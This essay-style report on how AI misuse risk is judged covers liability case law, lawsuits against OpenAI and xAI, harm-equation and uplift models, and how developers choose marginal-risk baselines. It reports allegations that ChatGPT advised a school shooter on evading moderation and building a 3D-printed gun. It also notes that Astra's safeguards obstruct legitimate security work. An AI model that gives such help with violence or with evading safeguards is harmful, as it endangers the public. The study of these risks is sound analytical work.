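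Outside copyright, the usual claim against a helper is aiding and abetting. A gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family relied on a statute covering anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that the platforms' algorithms recommended ISIS material to people likely to be interested.

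In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack on a nightclub. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a weak showing of one required a stronger showing of the other. The companies knew generally that ISIS used their services, but they gave it no special treatment, and the family did not allege that anyone had planned the attack on the platforms. Failing to remove ISIS accounts was passive, and the Court saw no duty to remove them. Otherwise, it reasoned, a telephone company could be liable for any crime if it knew the criminals were its customers.

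Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. In the unanimous opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or shown that the manufacturers wanted them to succeed. The companies' failure to develop serial numbers that criminals could not erase did not matter either, since no federal law required them to.

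Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so the doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and kept selling to him after federal officials warned that doctors who broke the law were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld its conviction. Morphine has lawful uses too, but the pharmacy had courted a customer whose orders made little sense unless he was breaking the law.

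These rulings protect sellers less broadly than they might appear to. *Cox Communications* concerns copyright, and *Taamneh* concerns a statute on aiding terrorism. A federal law shields gun makers from ordinary negligence suits, so the Court did not have to consider whether Smith & Wesson and the others had been careless. Boyer's estate accused Docusearch of carelessness, and that claim does not require proof that the seller wanted a crime to happen.

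### When several sources would each have been enough

A careless defendant is normally liable only for harm that it caused. Under the standard "but-for" test, a defendant caused the harm if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If Youens would have followed Boyer from her home anyway, the sale of her work address was not a but-for cause of her death. The test depends on what he would have done, which may differ from what he could have done. He was willing to pay $109 for an address, but he might not have been willing to wait outside a house for days, or a neighbour might have noticed him.

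The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a man works for ten years at each of three asbestos mines, none of which controls its dust. He inhales enough at each mine to cause mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and later develops the disease. Without the dust from any one mine, he would still have fallen ill because of the other two. The test therefore implies that none of the mines caused his cancer, although he would have stayed healthy if all three had controlled their dust.

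Many American courts avoid this result, as does the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. They treat each act that would have been enough to produce the harm by itself as a cause. Otherwise each mine could escape liability by pointing to the others' negligence, and the worker would get nothing because more than one company had wronged him.

Real asbestos cases are usually harder because doctors can rarely tell which exposure led to the tumour. The worker therefore cannot prove that any particular mine's dust was sufficient, or even that it contributed. California's Supreme Court held in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) that the worker only has to show that exposure to a defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor in his risk of cancer. Britain's highest court reached a similar result in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), allowing workers to recover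 from an employer that had materially increased their risk. In 2006 the same court limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months, so a victim of that disease can again claim the full amount from any one responsible employer.

These exceptions apply only to companies that exposed the worker to dust. The owner of a fourth mine, where he never worked, owes him nothing. If an offender got sufficient help from three chatbots, their developers would be in a similar position to the owners of the first three mines. If he used one chatbot but could have used another, the developer of the unused one is like the owner of the fourth mine, and the exception for several sufficient causes doesn't directly help his victim. The developer of the chatbot he used could argue that the offender would have got the same help elsewhere, and the court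 would have to decide whether that was true.

### Claims against AI developers

Courts are now considering how these rules apply to AI. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 30 new suits had arisen from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The killer, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had used ChatGPT. She killed eight people in February 2026, and 27 others were injured, according to *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026).

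The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and aiding and abetting. The company has responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) describes the dispute in more detail. OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed going to the police, but the company decided against it. She evidently regained access, since both sides cite her later conversations. According to press reports, ChatGPT advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

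The aiding and abetting claim looks difficult after *Taamneh*. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public, and the refusals make it harder to argue that the company wanted her to succeed, much as warnings to subscribers counted in Cox's favour. But OpenAI knew more than Cox did, because it could read what one user had written and its staff had discussed the danger she posed. If ChatGPT did advise her on weapons, it also did more than carry messages between other people.

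The negligence claim depends largely on what OpenAI alledgedly did wrong. The company denies having a duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a specific person. Courts seldom hold anyone liable for an omission, such as not calling the police, without a special relationship. The plaintiffs' case is probably stronger if it rests on ChatGPT's answers, because supplying dangerous advice is an act, as selling Boyer's address was. However, New Hampshire's ruling does not bind the California court, and Docusearch sold information about a named woman, while a chatbot's advice on weapons may not identify any particular victim.

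The two sides also disagree about whether a ChatGPT update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for Van Rootselaar to get. OpenAI cites a message in which she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. This suggests that the safeguards frustrated her and that she expected to find a substitute, but not that she found one as helpful.

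A similar dispute concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A suit by one victim's widow raises the issue from *Rice* again. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If the judge treats ChatGPT's answers as protected speech and adopts Luttig's caution about foreseeability, the widow may need evidence that OpenAI meant to help the gunman, which would be very hard to find.

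The suits over Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company, concern fake sexual images. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November 2026, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that the companies broke its trade practices law simply by offering Grok without good enough protections. That theory could succeed without proof that anyone at the company wanted the images made, and it does not depend on the newer laws against tools that undress people in photographs. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Law360) reports that a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom users had depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas. The company has also denied liability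 to a British lawmaker over fake images of her, according to *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026). None of these reports describes a ruling yet on whether a developer is to blame for a user's crime.

### From blame to forecasts

Risk assessors can reason about foreseeability as the New Hampshire court did. The court looked at how common stalking was, how stalkers found people and how badly such cases could end, and it did not need to predict that Youens would kill Boyer. An evaluator can ask the same questions about a model's likely users. But the court only had to decide whether the risk was foreseeable enough to create a duty, while an evaluator needs to estimate how large the risk is.

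Under the Betamax rule, a substantial lawful use protects the seller from one kind of claim, without anyone having to weigh that use against the harm. An AI evaluator does have to weigh the two. If one in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users misuses it, there are a thousand offenders, however useful the model is to everyone else.

Design choices can matter more in a forecast than in an aiding and abetting case. In *Grokster*, the missing filters helped show what the companies intended. An evaluator can ask how many offenders a filter would stop and how many honest users it would obstruct. If two developers release identical models with identical safeguards, the immediate risk is the same even if only one of them cares about preventing crime.

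A developer's victory in court is poor evidence that its model is safe. The Supreme Court accepted that gun makers' products reached traffickers and still ruled for the gun makers. A court asks whether the defendant was sufficiently connected to a crime that a known offender has already committed. An evaluator has to consider many people who have not yet acted, most of whom never will, and cannot identify a particular crime in advance.

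Developers may worry that testing for dangerous uses will create evidence against them. Under *Taamneh*, general knowledge that some users will break the law is not enough for aiding-and-abetting liability, so the tests should add little risk of that. In a negligence case, they could help show that a harm was foreseeable. But under a rule like New Hampshire's, a developer that avoided testing would still be judged on what it should have realized.

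Courts hold each of the three mines responsible so that the worker gets compensation, not because controlling the dust at any one of them would have saved him. An evaluator who wants to know what prevention would achieve should report that controlling the dust at only one mine would not have prevented his cancer, but controlling it at all three would have.

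## How does a fall in cost become more harm, or a different harm?

A forecaster who wants to know how much crime a cheaper tool will cause can start by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm per year = people who try × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this equation to cyberattacks and measures harm in dollars. If 20 people each make five attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds and each success does $3,000 of damage, the expected harm is $30,000 a year.

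Total harm is the number of people who try, times the attempts each person makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. A fall in cost can change all four numbers. More people try, because the old cost deterred some of them, and each can make more attempts. An attempt is more likely to succeed, since the same effort gets the offender further or leaves time to correct mistakes. Damage per success can rise if offenders take on bigger targets, or fall if attempts take so little money or effort that smaller targets become worthwhile. Because the numbers multiply, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If all four double, the harm is 16 times as great.

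### How much effort people will spend

The number of people who attempt a harm depends on how much effort they are willing to spend. Suppose a harm requires 1,000 hours of work, and ten people would spend that long on it. A hundred people, including those ten, would spend at least 100 hours, and 1,000 people would spend at least 10 hours.

Suppose only ten people attempt a harmful task. Then a tool cuts the work to 100 hours, and 100 people attempt it. Attempts have risen tenfold, even though each of the 90 newcomers could have done the same thing before by working longer.

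The increase is larger if offenders make repeated attempts. If the original ten still spend 1,000 hours each, they can now make ten attempts apiece, which brings the total to at least 190. A fraudster might do that, but someone with a grudge against one person probably wouldn't.

But the newcomers may succeed less often. Suppose the original ten make one attempt each and succeed half the time, while 90 newcomers make one attempt each and succeed one time in 20. Attempts rise tenfold, but successes rise only from 5 to 9.5, so the harm less than doubles.

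The same cut in cost can also have very different effects on different populations. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Population | Would spend 1,000 hours or more | Would spend 100 or more | Would spend 10 or more | Attempts when the job falls from 1,000 to 100 hours | Attempts when it falls from 100 to 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Rise tenfold | Rise tenfold |
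| Few in the middle | 10 | 11 | 1,000 | Rise by one | Rise about 91-fold |
| Only the determined | 10 | 10 | 10 | No change | No change |
| Only the casual | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Stay at zero | Rise from zero to 1,000 |

For determined people, the "already possible" argument is nearly right, at least about how many of them try. People put off by the effort are easier to misjudge, because an assessor who saw the first fall in cost make almost no difference might expect the next one to be harmless too. Assessors rarely know which group they are dealing with, since people who considered a crime and decided it was too much work seldom leave a record.

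Whether harm increases depends on the cost of the whole job, and a tool may make only one part of it cheaper. One example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, although phishing had seemed an obvious use for language models. A non-profit group's count of phishing rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domain names.

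Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not the main thing holding phishers back. If writing takes 5 hours of a 100-hour operation, eliminating that work cuts the total time by only 5%. If willingness is evenly spread across the population, that would raise attempts by about 5%. They also mention Cormac Herley's older argument that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better prose would be of little use to those scammers.

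Their data stop in 2024, and they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking into machines) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT. ChatGPT may not have caused these increases, but the figure for voice phishing is plausible because a convincing phone call used to take up a person's time for every victim, while an email could always go to thousands of people at once.

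### Time-cost curves

In the invented example, the job takes a fixed number of hours and anyone who puts them in can complete it. In practice, more time usually improves the chance of success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this for a hypothetical AI assistant. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit.) The main parts of its "uplift model" are a time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success for each amount of time a person might spend, and the distribution of time that people are willing to spend.

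The risk in a given situation is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how common it is for people to spend that long. The integral is just the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Clymer and colleagues calculate R with the assistant and again without it, and the uplift is the difference. (Their printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the curve for an assistant that has no safeguards, which is evidently a slip, since they define a separate curve for having no assistant at all.) Safeguards enter the model as extra time, so the same chance of success costs the offender more hours.

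A small invented case shows how the calculation works. There are 100 attempts a year.

| Hours spent | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | Chance with it | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 300 | 25 | 1% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

The assistant raises the number of successes from 0.75 a year to 2.95. If each success does $10 million of damage, the uplift is $22 million a year. The mix of offenders also changes. The five most persistent people account for two-thirds of the successes without the assistant but about a third with it, even though it doubles their own chance of success.

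Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, so a fall in cost can raise harm only by making attempts more likely to succeed. The model can still include a person who would spend 100 hours on a 1,000-hour job, by counting them as an attempt that fails without the assistant and succeeds with it.

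But the model counts a novice's effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, on the assumption that nobody can succeed in less time. This excludes anyone who would spend only one evening on the project. The model also leaves out people who would start only after hearing that the job had become easy.

A model that assumes the same number of attempts with and without an AI assistant can underestimate the harm the assistant adds, even if that number is high. Suppose the assistant raises attempts from 10 to 100 a year and the chance of success from 1% to 5%. Successes then rise from 0.1 to 5 a year, an increase of 4.9. Fixing attempts at 10 gives an increase of only 0.4. Fixing them at 100 gives 4.0, which is much closer but still too low, because it assumes 100 attempts without the assistant when there would have been only 10. A modeller can avoid the error by estimating attempts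 separately for each case.

Harm can also lag behind a fall in cost. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation, with illustrative values, in which an assistant's safeguards suddenly stopped working. The risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because novices need a long time to complete this kind of attempt. A first month without a rise in harm after a model's release is therefore weak evidence that the model has not made such a harm easier.

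### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues do let the number of attempts change. They modelled nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they used historical data and expert review to estimate the four numbers in the harm equation for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. They then re-estimated them for attackers with unrestricted access to either the best AI available in October 2025 or a more capable AI that could reliably complete every task in two standard tests of hacking skill.

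They distinguish three kinds of gain for the attacker. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. "Volume uplift" is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, where the total is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes. "Target uplift" is the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. They give no formula for target uplift.

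With the AI of October 2025, expected harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing increased the most. None of the four numbers was consistently the main cause, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimators gave reasons for this such as the greater risk of detection and a shortage of infrastructure.

The clearest case of more of the same harm is the data breach scenario, in which fairly unskilled criminals buy stolen passwords and use them to take data. AI did not improve their chance of success, but the volume of attacks rose more than in almost any other scenario.

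The evidence on targets was mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, more attackers went after small firms, but the number going after large firms changed little. For sabotage of infrastructure such as power and water systems, more attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks increased less on large facilities than on small ones.

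In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell. The stated reason was that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues think the fall was also partly due to how the estimators expressed uncertainty. The baseline allowed for a small chance of very large losses, while the estimates with AI often covered a narrower range that left out some of those extreme cases, which lowered the average.

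Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts, and a human expert then looked for implausible answers.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes as much as 70% lower. As a result, the human experts estimated a far larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. So the forecast is least reliable on how many people will try and how often, which a fall in cost affects most directly.

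If the simulated experts were too cautious in the other eight scenarios as well, those estimates of harm are too low. Assuming that attackers can get past any safeguards pushes the estimates up, as does leaving out most of what defenders might do in response. It isn't clear which error is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think comparisons between scenarios are already useful. The estimates for the best AI of October 2025 are also out of date, and the higher estimates for an AI that completes every test task may now be the better guide.

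### When more becomes different

The harm equation works best when the offenders, victims and defences stay much the same. It becomes less reliable when a group that never committed the crime starts committing it, when the four numbers start to affect one another, or when the harm reaches people the equation doesn't count. These failures suggest four possible signs that a harm is different in kind.

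New offenders are the most obvious sign of a difference in kind, but their presence alone is not enough. The 90 newcomers in the invented example had not tried before, and if that were sufficient, every increase in crime would be a difference in kind. A better test is whether a recognizable group, such as people with no training, can now do something that practically nobody in the group could do before. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no amateur attempts this without AI, past data are little help, and precautions aimed at the old offenders may miss the new ones, just as vetting laboratory staff does nothing about someone working in a garage.

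The arrival of amateur attackers is a real change for a police force or a software company, because they have to know who might attack. But not everyone would classify it as a new kind of harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list a "broadened attacker base" separately from "novelty", which they reserve for attacks that were infeasible without AI.

When an attack becomes cheaper, it can create new victims among people who were previously not worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in ten. It is profitable only against victims who would lose more than $10,000. If the cost falls to $10, anyone with more than $100 to lose becomes a possible target. The higher cost had protected these people, much as practical obscurity does. The ransomware estimates don't show this kind of change. Criminals were already attacking small firms, so more attacks on them increase an existing harm.

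The third sign is a scale that existing defences can't handle. A fraud unit might be able to investigate 100 cases a month. If cases rise from 50 to 80, it can still investigate all of them. If they rise to 1,000, it can investigate at most one in ten, which makes fraud less risky and attracts more offenders. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether the detection rate or the damage per case changes as cases increase. If neither changes, the increase is only more of the same harm.

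The fourth sign is a loss of trust among people nobody has targeted. If a bank stops taking instructions by telephone because criminals can imitate its customers' voices, customers who have never received a fraudulent call also lose the service. The harm equation leaves out their loss because it counts only the damage from successful attempts.

Loss of trust is the hardest sign to test, because alarming news stories can also make people suspicious, even where the crime is rare. An evaluator would need to compare people who were never targeted in places with many attacks and in places with few. If both groups are equally distrustful, publicity may be a better explanation than the attacks. The loss of trust would still be real, but much harder to attribute to one new tool.

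### Where OpenAI draws the line

The "net new" criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers both an increase in an existing harm and a different harm, because a change in the harm's scale, its cost or who commits it is enough to meet the criterion. In the invented example, completing the job in 100 hours would qualify.

OpenAI's two danger levels are supposed to separate more of an existing harm (High) from a different harm (Critical). Its specific thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI do not all separate the two in the same way.

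For biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can help novices make known weapons. It describes the resulting risk as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which corresponds to the first three numbers in the harm equation. A model is Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated biological agent with no human involvement. Scientists may have known about that agent for decades, so the threat doesn't have to be new for a model to be Critical. OpenAI therefore treats removing people from the process as a change in the kind of harm, whereas it treats helping untrained people as an increase in an existing harm.

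A model reaches High for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that stop criminals from attacking on a larger scale. OpenAI says this could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. An increase in attacks that overwhelms defences would be a difference in kind by the third test above, but OpenAI puts it in High, the lower level.

OpenAI does the reverse for AI research. One indicator of Critical is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Only the time taken has changed, but OpenAI places this in the upper level because its current methods of oversight might not keep up. That is a good reason, but it would also apply to a large enough surge in ordinary cyberattacks.

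In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that because a risk has to meet all five of the framework's entry requirements, the policy covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. A gradual loss of trust could qualify as net new, but it would probably fail the requirements that the risk be measurable and that severe harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

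In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found flaws in an operating system that, used together, gave an ordinary user full control.

Astra was also cheaper to use. It turned far more of a set of 20 recent browser flaws into working attacks than OpenAI's previous model did, while producing much less text. A model can therefore both make old attacks cheaper and make new ones possible, and an assessor who records only its danger level will miss the first effect.

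OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating, with stronger safeguards and with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected users, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The definitions may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising the framework in August because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

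### When defenders' costs fall too

A tool that cuts the cost of finding software flaws does so for the software's owner as well as for attackers. If the owner finds and fixes flaws first, attacks become less likely to succeed. Suppose attempts rise from 10 to 100 a year while the chance of success falls from 50% to 4%. Successful attacks then fall from five a year to four. Harm falls only if defenders reduce the chance of success, or the damage per successful attack, by a larger factor than the rise in attempts.

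It is disputed whether defenders can keep up with attackers who use AI. Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though they think a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. When they reviewed the evidence in 2025, security teams were using AI to detect intrusions but not widely to decide which flaws mattered and fix them. Slow repair matters because attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and then get people to install it.

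OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is more hopeful about the present. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders a meaningful advantage. OpenAI sells these AI tools, so it has a reason to be optimistic. The two views are compatible, because Guo and colleagues consider AI that both attackers and defenders can use, while OpenAI wants defenders to repair their systems before the strongest hacking abilities become widely available.

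Restricting access in this way also hinders people with good reasons to use the model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and expected them to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants. A safeguard that delays both an attack and a repair by a week may prevent very little harm.

Clymer and colleagues note that some developers might argue that their AI models make society more resilient, so that the overall effect is safe even if some people misuse them. In the uplift model, the evaluator would account for this by lowering the damage per success or the chance of success. If the improvement comes from the AI model itself, however, the evaluator should include it only in the calculation for the world with that model. Including it in the calculation for the world without the model as well would underestimate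 the model's benefit.

Lawful benefits that prevent no harm need a separate entry. A programmer who finishes work an hour early has benefited, but no one is safer from fraud as a result, so including that hour in the harm equation would make the model look less dangerous than it is. The hour should still count in the final decision, because omitting it would understate the model's usefulness.

The people who gain may also differ from the people at risk. A large software company can use AI to repair a flaw and send the update to millions of customers, but a small water utility may have old equipment and nobody to install the update. Some harms also can't be repaired the way software can. For example, if a model makes it easy for strangers to find a person's home address, it can't make them forget the address afterward.

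## What should a new AI model be compared with?

Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with and without a single hypothetical AI assistant, so the meaning of "without" is clear. But someone who lacks the newest model still has older models, rival models, a search engine and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. An assessor has to decide which of these to include in the "without" case.

Suppose 21 of every 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with a new model's help. The table shows how the same novices would do with other kinds of help. All the numbers are invented.

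| What novices have instead | Successes per 100 | Difference the new model makes | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 2 | +19 | How much has AI as a whole changed what novices can do? |
| The tools of a fixed past year | 4 | +17 | How much has changed since that year? |
| The developer's previous model | 16 | +5 | What does this release add to what the company already offers? |
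| The best model now available | 20 | +1 | What does it add for people who already use the best model? |
| A human expert's advice | 35 | −14 | Can the model replace a scarce specialist? |

Every row is correct. A critic could say that the model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed, and the developer could reply that it adds one percentage point.

One advantage of comparing a new model with a world without AI is that there is historical data on that world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating the risk when nobody uses language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies. The comparison works less well for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because that danger doesn't exist without AI and so all of it counts as marginal risk.

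Comparing a model with its predecessor is convenient because the developer has both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its baseline, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. But with this method, the measured increase depends on how often a company releases models. A company that splits one large improvement into ten releases will report ten small increases. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever.

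A human expert is a sensible baseline when a shortage of experts prevents the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches it if the team no longer needs to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. However, a model that gives worse advice than an expert may still be unsafe, because most novices have no expert to ask and an expert can refuse to help.

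Sometimes the baseline is whatever the new system will replace. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is meant for organizations that want to replace an existing process with AI but can't check which gives the right answers, perhaps because the outcome will take years to appear. It compares the new system with the old one instead of measuring the absolute risk of each. Williams and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new chatbot is added to those that people already use.

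### The six steps of 2024

Assessors in nuclear energy and transport used marginal risk before AI assessors did. Much of its current use in AI goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and which the developer cannot take back. They adapted a method from computer security and proposed six steps for assessing a possible misuse:

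1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

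An assessor who skips the third step may report a risk that existing defences already handle. For example, a filter that catches phishing emails may work just as well when an AI model wrote them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons lacked the fourth step, the evidence of added risk. Without it, they could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong. The incomplete analyses also helped explain why researchers disagreed so much, since they had analyzed different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

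The team then worked through two misuses itself. It found considerable marginal risk from one of them, fake sexual images. People had been making these with Photoshop for years, but open models let non-experts make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop. So the six steps can count making an existing harm easier as added risk, provided that the assessor considers who could do it before and how easily.

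The team found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The second assumption is weaker now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for hacking. Astra is not an open model, so its rating doesn't contradict a finding about the open models of 2024, but it shows how quickly such findings go out of date.

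Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. The method also leaves the choice of baseline open. Assessors may compare open models with older technology, closed models or a hypothetical alternative, so two assessors can follow all six steps and reach different answers. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), which recommends comparing AI search tools with ordinary web search, notes that the six steps lack exact criteria for the assessment.

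Other researchers took up the approach. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, restated the six steps within months. Guo and colleagues divided a cyberattack into seven stages and compared AI with traditional methods at each. Tse and colleagues compare a new open model with closed models as well as older tools, and recommend the most intensive testing for any open model that surpasses the closed ones. They report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, more than two years after the six steps appeared.

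The question has also narrowed. Kapoor and colleagues compared a world with open models to a world without any, while a developer usually wants to know the effect of a single release. If every developer takes all the other models as given, nobody measures the models' combined effect.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen named two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is fixed at the world before modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a riskier one. The name "pre-AI" is loose, since their example is the technology of 2023, when many people already used chatbots.

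The wording of several policies shows the inconsistency they found among developers. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their policies as of 2025.

| Company and subject | What the company compares a model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | "tools available in 2021" | Fixed |
| OpenAI, AI that improves AI | Its researchers' work, and the pace of progress, in 2024 | Fixed |
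| OpenAI, hacking | "existing bottlenecks" | No date |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "best AI models as of 2023" | Fixed |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Nothing specific | Not stated |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other advanced models | Moving |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open models | Moving |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear whether it includes AI models |

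The difference between a 2021 baseline and a 2023 baseline matters because ChatGPT was released in between. Help that any 2023 chatbot could have given counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline for biology but not under Anthropic's. Anthropic's baseline has also changed. An early description of its safety levels, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, compared models with "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)".

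The phrase "net new" also means different things at different companies. OpenAI's test excludes advanced AI from the existing tools with which a new model is compared. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies in the table, Meta asks whether people could already cause an outcome with existing tools, "including other frontier models". If a rival's model already gives some dangerous help, the same help from a new model can count as net new under OpenAI's test but not under Meta's.

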